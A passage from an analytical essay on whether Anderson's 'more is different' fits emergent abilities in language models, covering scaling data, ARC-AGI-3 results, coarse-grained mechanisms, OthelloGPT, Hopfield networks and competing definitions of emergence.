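One example is the link between loss and ability. Since 2024, companies have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan explains that the loss from the first stage of training can forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but does not depend on reinforcement learning. The post compares loss with Anthropic's own capability index. The table shows some of the figures for OpenAI models, as given in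 oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is less capable than o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The loss thresholds from 2024 may still hold for models that have had only the first stage of training, but they no longer predict what a finished model can do.

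Capability growth has also changed pace. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizons accelerated in the same year. The report links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

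In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If so, the steady trend reflected particular companies' training methods at particular times. The curve relating capability to benchmark score doesn't depend on that trend and may be more robust.

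### What "more" refers to now

In Anderson's essay, "more" means more particles, and on the benchmark plots of 2022 it meant larger models or more training compute. It is harder to say what "more" refers to in recent jumps.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players start without knowing the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), both with the standard setup.

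The Rosetta Stone model can fit such a rise without a break in capability. Going from 1% to 70% requires a(c − d) to increase by about 5.5. At the faster rate of 0.69 a year, capability grows by 0.46 in eight months, so the benchmark would need a slope of about 12, twice that of the worked example. If the slope were lower, capability would have to have grown faster than before. Ho and colleagues warn that scores on a single benchmark cannot distinguish these cases.

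Part of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around the models, not from training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once that software let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup. Because both of Astra's scores belong to the same model, they would appear at the same training compute on a scaling plot.

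Outsiders can't say how much of the rise between March and November came from scale. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but Anthropic has now released some information about its own models. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, so the later stage of training didn't add a large amount of compute beyond it. The remaining models may have used more.

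The estimates by Ho and colleagues point the same way. They compared Llama models of different sizes, which gave

c = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is about 0.17 and b measures the quality of the training method. The best models' b rose by about 0.30 a year, a little over half of the total growth in capability. Put another way, developers needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability, though the estimates range from no reduction at all to a factor of 50.

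In the worked example, the formula gives two ways for the score to rise from 5% to 95%. Developers would need about 340 times as much compute if the training method stayed the same. If compute stayed the same and methods kept improving at the estimated rate, the same rise would take about 3.3 years. Plotted against time, the score would follow the same S-shaped curve in both cases, but only the first would involve an increase in anything that Kaplan and colleagues called scale in 2020.

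A jump of the second kind fits Anderson's slogan poorly. Wei and colleagues defined emergence as a qualitative change that results from a quantitative one. If a better training method produces the new ability while compute and size stay the same, there is no increase in quantity to explain it. Similarly, graphite and diamond are both made of carbon atoms, and they differ because of how the atoms are arranged, not how many there are. A physicist could still look for laws of the whole crystal in either one.

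Someone could defend the slogan by giving "more" a wider meaning, such as more reinforcement learning or more tokens of reasoning before each answer. Researchers could plot scores against these quantities. Defining "more" as more capability would not help, because researchers calculate capability from the scores it is supposed to explain.

Scale and training methods are also hard to separate completely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in method help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Progress that looks purely algorithmic may therefore depend on earlier growth in scale. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses over 300 times as much compute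 as the largest GPT-3 model did. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

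## 2025 and 2026: complexity scientists and philosophers dispute the citation

If it is unclear what "more" refers to in recent capability gains, the comparison with Anderson depends largely on the word "different". Krakauer and colleagues argue that most machine-learning researchers have missed what Anderson meant by it. Two of the three authors study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, and the third is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins. Their article began circulating in 2025 and appeared in a Royal Society journal in 2026.

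Krakauer and colleagues point to a survey by Berti and colleagues of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously as models or datasets grow. Krakauer and colleagues read "different" as referring to new coarse-grained variables and the rules that govern them. Together these form an effective theory, which predicts what a system does without reference to the level below. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses quantities such as pressure rather than the position of each molecule.

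They describe such variables as "screening off" the details, which in terms of probability means

P(future | summary, details) = P(future | summary)

In other words, anyone who knows the summary gains nothing by also learning the details. The carry in addition is a summary of this kind. To get the tens digit of 556 + 497, we need to know whether the units column produced a carry, but not which digits produced it. The carry reduces the 100 possible pairs of units digits to two cases: 45 pairs produce a carry and 55 don't. If a language model adds like this, some signal inside it should represent the carry, and changing the 6 and 7 to 8 and 9 should not change the tens digit.

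This reading fits Anderson's examples well, since the handedness of sugar and the shape of a nucleus are variables of this kind. It gives less weight to his point that people can't in practice work out how large systems behave from the fundamental laws. Krakauer and colleagues treat surprise as a fact about the observer and do not require an abrupt change.

### Five conditions

According to Krakauer and colleagues, the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

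- Scaling: adding more components of a generic kind leads to a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation permits a new description.
- Compression: the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to encode regularities.
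- Generalisation: what the system learns from one task helps it with different tasks.

Only criticality involves an abrupt change, and it also requires a new description, so a benchmark jump meets at most the first requirement. Krakauer and colleagues also object to using scale as the horizontal axis. Unlike temperature, which is a single quantity, "scale" stands for a huge number of interdependent parameters, a body of human writing, or both.

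"At least some" is vague, however, and a system can fairly easily meet some of the conditions. The small networks that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo trained to compress photographs used compressed representations at every size, but that hardly makes them a case of "more is different". The conditions are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a definition. Elsewhere in the article, Krakauer and colleagues state a clearer minimum, a coarse-grained description that is shorter than the original and still predicts what the system will do.

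### Why a trained system needs internal evidence

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed because of how large numbers of silicon and oxygen atoms bond. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts with simple interactions produce complex behaviour. Brains, economies and language models are the "knowledge-in" kind, because they take in facts and rules from an already complex environment.

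The two kinds require different evidence. All the silicon atoms in quartz are alike, so a property that no single atom has must come from their arrangement. But training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, using text by people who can already add and translate. A correct answer might come from a compact mechanism or from a vast number of separate adjustments, each suited to a narrow range of questions. In the extreme case, the model would have an internal counterpart for every detail of its environment and no coarse-grained variables. Its answers could look the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internals.

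Krakauer and colleagues make the same point with a comparison to an unfinished program. A sorting program may sort nothing until its final loop is added and then sort every list, yet the earlier lines still do exactly what they did before. So a jump is not sufficient for emergence, though jumps in language models may arise differently.

They write that we would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, but their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking birds and associative memory, which evolution or learning has shaped. A behaviour's origin therefore can't determine whether it is emergent. That depends on whether the process that shaped the system left it with a coarse-grained mechanism.

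### The board inside OthelloGPT

One of their possible examples comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Researchers trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, only on sequences of legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal signals represented the state of the board.

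The board is a good coarse-grained variable. The legal moves depend on the current position and whose turn it is, and many sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A model that tracks the board can ignore the order of the earlier moves.

Krakauer and colleagues cite another study, according to which the internal model was a large "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb. They also see only weak evidence that OthelloGPT uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves. That representation is still closer to Anderson's idea than a benchmark jump is, and its discovery did not depend on making a model larger.

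They find some other results suggestive, including the grammatical structure that forms in BERT during training. They also mention language models that can continue numerical data from a physical system without further training on such data, which is evidence of generalisation. But they judge the case for emergence in language models incomplete. No theory yet distinguishes the tasks a larger model can do simply because it has more capacity from those that require it to reorganise.

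### Measuring compression in a small network

In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) cite both Anderson and Krakauer and colleagues, and try to measure this kind of compression. They use a network that predicts the next step in data from chaotic systems, rather than a language model. It has 500 randomly connected units, which stay fixed during training, and a trained layer of ten units that summarises their activity.

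They use two measures. The first compares how well the summary V predicts its own next state with how well the individual units X predict it:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₜⁱ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information, or how much we learn about B from knowing A. Rajpal and Goodman also correct for information that pairs of units share. The second measure, Λ, compares networks whose 500 units have different settings. It is 1 if what the summary encodes reveals nothing about those settings, and 0 if it reveals as much as the units' own activity does. Anderson's examples suggest that a law needs a regularity that survives changes in the parts, and a high Λ is close to that.

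Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training, with half of the rise coming within eight passes through the data. Ψ fell at first and then climbed, getting halfway up only after about 40 passes. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled what the network had to predict, Λ still rose to about 0.85, but Ψ never recovered. Ψ's recovery therefore depended on learning the real pattern in the data.

The prediction error fell steadily, so it alone would not have revealed that Ψ had changed direction. The result still does not prove emergence. A positive Ψ would be sufficient by Rajpal and Goodman's criterion, but Ψ stayed negative throughout, and they interpret only its changes.

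### A reply about human experts

Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard for "emergent intelligence", which means using a few coarse-grained ideas to solve many kinds of problem, often by analogy. They call this doing "more with less" and think no one has shown that language models do it. Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that people rarely do it either.

Kilov cites an experiment in which participants read about a general who splits up an army to attack a fortress from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When nobody told them the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 found the solution. In another version, participants were given a hint to use the story, and all of them found it. Kilov also describes surgeons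 whose skill at one procedure doesn't carry over to closely related ones, and concludes that expertise is mostly a large stock of specialised responses.

This is a reasonable challenge to the standard for intelligence, but it does not affect the reading of Anderson, and Kilov does not dispute that emergent capabilities require new internal representations. A system made of a million narrow specialists might deserve to be called intelligent even if no new law governs the whole system.

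### Novelty without a threshold

McKenzie, a physicist, is less critical of Wei and colleagues in the July 2026 version of his review. He calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and the individual parts do not. He lists discontinuity and unpredictability among the features people associate with emergence, but says nobody has established whether they are necessary or sufficient for a property to be emergent in this sense.

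McKenzie writes that the arrival of ChatGPT made it seem as though the field had gone through a phase transition, and that Wei and colleagues made this idea "concrete and rigorous". "Concrete" is fair, because they named tasks, models and amounts of compute, but "rigorous" is too generous by the standards McKenzie sets out a few pages later. He explains that physicists usually identify a new state of matter by a broken symmetry and an order parameter, and that finding the right ones can take work worthy of a Nobel Prize. He adds that discontinuities exist only in the infinite limit, so researchers need great care to show a transition with data from finite systems. Wei and colleagues identified no order parameter or infinite limit for the benchmark jumps.

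McKenzie quotes the argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that the jump results from the choice of metric, and does not try to refute it. He concludes that researchers are struggling to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities. This is only a minor problem for his definition of emergence, since an ability can be novel whether it appears suddenly or gradually. He also isn't surprised that abilities are hard to predict, because physicists can rarely predict new states of matter even in materials that are much better understood than language models.

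But McKenzie's definition gives thresholds no special status. No single parameter can answer a trivia question, so GPT-3's steadily improving TriviaQA scores are as good an example of novelty as its sudden improvement at addition. He also suggests comparing a system with a random configuration of itself, and notes that some models perform almost randomly below a threshold. But a large model with random parameters would fail at both trivia and addition, so this comparison separates trained models from untrained ones, not large from small.

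### A neural network with a lawful threshold

McKenzie's review also describes a neural network in which a threshold does follow a law. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed a model of associative memory that drew on Anderson's work on spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. Its network has N neurons, each in state +1 or −1 like a spin in the Ising model, and the strengths of the connections between them store P patterns. If the network starts from a damaged version of a stored pattern, it can settle into the correct one.

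A standard order parameter for this network is the overlap between its state and a stored pattern:

m = (1/N) Σ ξᵢSᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the state of neuron i and ξᵢ is its value in the pattern. Perfect recall gives an overlap of 1, and an unrelated state gives roughly 0. With little noise, the network can recall its stored patterns if P is below about 0.14N, so a network of 1,000 neurons can store about 140 patterns. Above the limit, it settles into states that don't match the stored patterns.

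Suppose researchers tested networks of different sizes on 1,000 patterns. The networks would start to succeed at about 1,000/0.14, or 7,100 neurons. With 2,000 patterns, the threshold would move to about 14,300. On a plot against size, the threshold would look much like a capability jump, but the law concerns the ratio P/N and predicts where the threshold will be. It also holds under some changes to the parts. Hopfield assumed that any two neurons affect each other equally, and later researchers found that the essential behaviour remained without this assumption.

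So a neural network can have a level-specific law, and a threshold in size can follow from that law. For most benchmark tasks, nobody knows what quantity should replace P. Gu and colleagues came closest with their formula for how often a fact must occur before a model of a given size will learn it.

### Does nonlinearity make the thresholds emergent?

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík offers a more general defence of emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities of language models come from the nonlinear interaction of many simple neurons. In a linear network, multiplying the input x by one layer's weights W₁ and then by the next layer's weights W₂ gives

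W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

so a single layer with weights W₂W₁ could replace both. Nonlinear functions between the layers prevent this, and later layers can then build on patterns that earlier ones have found. The resulting abilities belong to the whole network, and Havlík thinks that nobody can derive them from a description of each neuron. We may have to train the network and see.

On this view, the disputes about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss the point. Havlík calls the definition by Wei and colleagues "too phenomenological" because it describes the shape of a curve and not what happens inside the network. If developers had only ever built large models, he argues, no ability would count as emergent under that definition, even though the models would work in exactly the same way. This is a good objection to defining emergence by comparison with smaller models.

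But his argument supports emergence in general, not thresholds. The smallest and largest GPT-3 models have the same kind of nonlinear layers. If nonlinear cooperation is enough for emergence, the small model's abilities are emergent too, as are abilities that improve smoothly. Havlík would probably accept this, since he rejects the idea that only sudden, unpredictable abilities are emergent. He also points out that phase transitions in physics depend on quantities such as temperature, not on scale.

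He also cites evidence that changing one weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ at the start of training can alter the outcome as much as choosing new random weights. He sees this sensitivity as a sign of complex dynamics like those of the weather. It helps explain why people can't work out a network's abilities from its parts. But a law of the kind Anderson described requires something that stays the same when the details change. For example, a tiny disturbance can ruin a weather forecast for a particular day without changing the average temperature in July.

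Havlík comes closer to proposing a law when he discusses grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. If this happens in a similar way across many domains, he writes, it may be a regularity or even a law. It would describe the course of training rather than a threshold in model size.

### One word, several meanings

Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, find at least four meanings of "emergent properties" in research on language models:

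- properties that a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it for them
- properties that a model learned from its training data
- properties that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones
- properties that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

Rogers and Luccioni suggest that "learned properties" would be a clearer name for the second group. They question the comparison with smaller models when a smaller model can achieve the same behaviour, as has happened with several of the 2022 thresholds. CSET calls the language-model definition "related—but distinct" from the one used in complex systems research.

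Philosophers and physicists don't agree on a definition of emergence either. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) classify types of emergence by how a theory of the whole relates to a theory of the parts, without asking whether the higher-level properties are novel or unexpected. Their approach gives surprise even less importance than McKenzie's does.

The table compares three definitions of emergence. Wei and colleagues ask whether an ability appears only in larger models, McKenzie asks whether the parts lack it, and Krakauer and colleagues ask whether there is a coarse-grained internal mechanism.

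| Case | Only in larger models? | Do the parts lack it? | Coarse-grained mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's three-digit addition | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| GPT-3's answers to trivia questions | No | Yes | Unknown |
| OthelloGPT's representation of the board | Not tested | Yes | Disputed |
| Recall in Hopfield's network | Yes, for a fixed number of patterns | Yes | Yes |

Someone can therefore correctly call GPT-3's addition emergent, as long as they say which definition they are using. But treating evidence for one definition as evidence for another is a mistake.

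### In defence of a loose citation

Wei and colleagues can reply that they never claimed to have found a new law. They said only that they would "consider" their general definition, and calling it "rooted" in Anderson's essay is a weak claim. They also cited Anderson as one of five examples of work on emergence in several sciences. Another of the five is Harper and Lewis's introduction to a collection on economics. According to McKenzie, Harper and Lewis note that economists define emergence in different ways.

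A working definition based on scores was also practical, because in 2022 researchers could compare published results for models such as Gopher and PaLM, but most could not examine the models' parameters. Doctors can similarly define a fever as a temperature above 38 °C before they know its cause. They can use the definition to decide which patients to examine, and it would be a mistake only if they treated all fevers as one disease.

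Wei defends the idea on similar grounds in his blog post on common arguments about emergent abilities, which does not mention Anderson. He says that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. To the objection that models of closely spaced sizes would show a smooth rise, he replies that a flat stretch followed by a rise is still notable because nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. He accepts that the definition is trivially true if the smaller models are small enough, since a model with one or two parameters can do almost nothing.

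Wei adds that researchers could predict some of GPT-4's results from far smaller models, while other behaviour was unpredictable even from models with half the compute. The finetuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues have since narrowed this difference a little. This is consistent with Wei's position, since he had said that a smooth measure would be very significant if it made such predictions possible. His claim was about forecasting and doesn't depend on Anderson's argument.

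The defence is weaker where Wei and colleagues use "phase transition" as another name for emergence, because that term suggests a specific theory. It also doesn't cover later researchers' use of the citation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims that Anderson's thesis "legitimizes the expectation" of abrupt reorganisations in large neural networks. His essay gives no reason to expect abrupt changes in particular, since even its opening series of molecules changes gradually.

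*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and quotes Anderson as defining "emergent abilities for complex systems", but his essay doesn't contain the quoted sentence. The wording closely matches a paraphrase of Anderson in the survey by Berti and colleagues, which seems to be the source of the quotation.

But Shu and colleagues also write that broken symmetry in physics depends on a specific material basis and does not carry over directly to language models. They instead propose a mathematical theory in which emergent intelligence exists only if a model's performance approaches a definite limit as its size, data and training steps all go to infinity.

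This recalls Anderson's point that phase transitions become sharp only in infinite systems, but a quantity can have a limit without having a sharp transition. A score of 1 − 1/N, for example, approaches 1 as N grows, without any sudden change. In the magnet whose spins all point the same way, by contrast, the limit jumps from −1 to +1 as the field changes sign. For a comparable result, Shu and colleagues would need to show that some quantity changes smoothly in every finite model and jumps in the infinite one.
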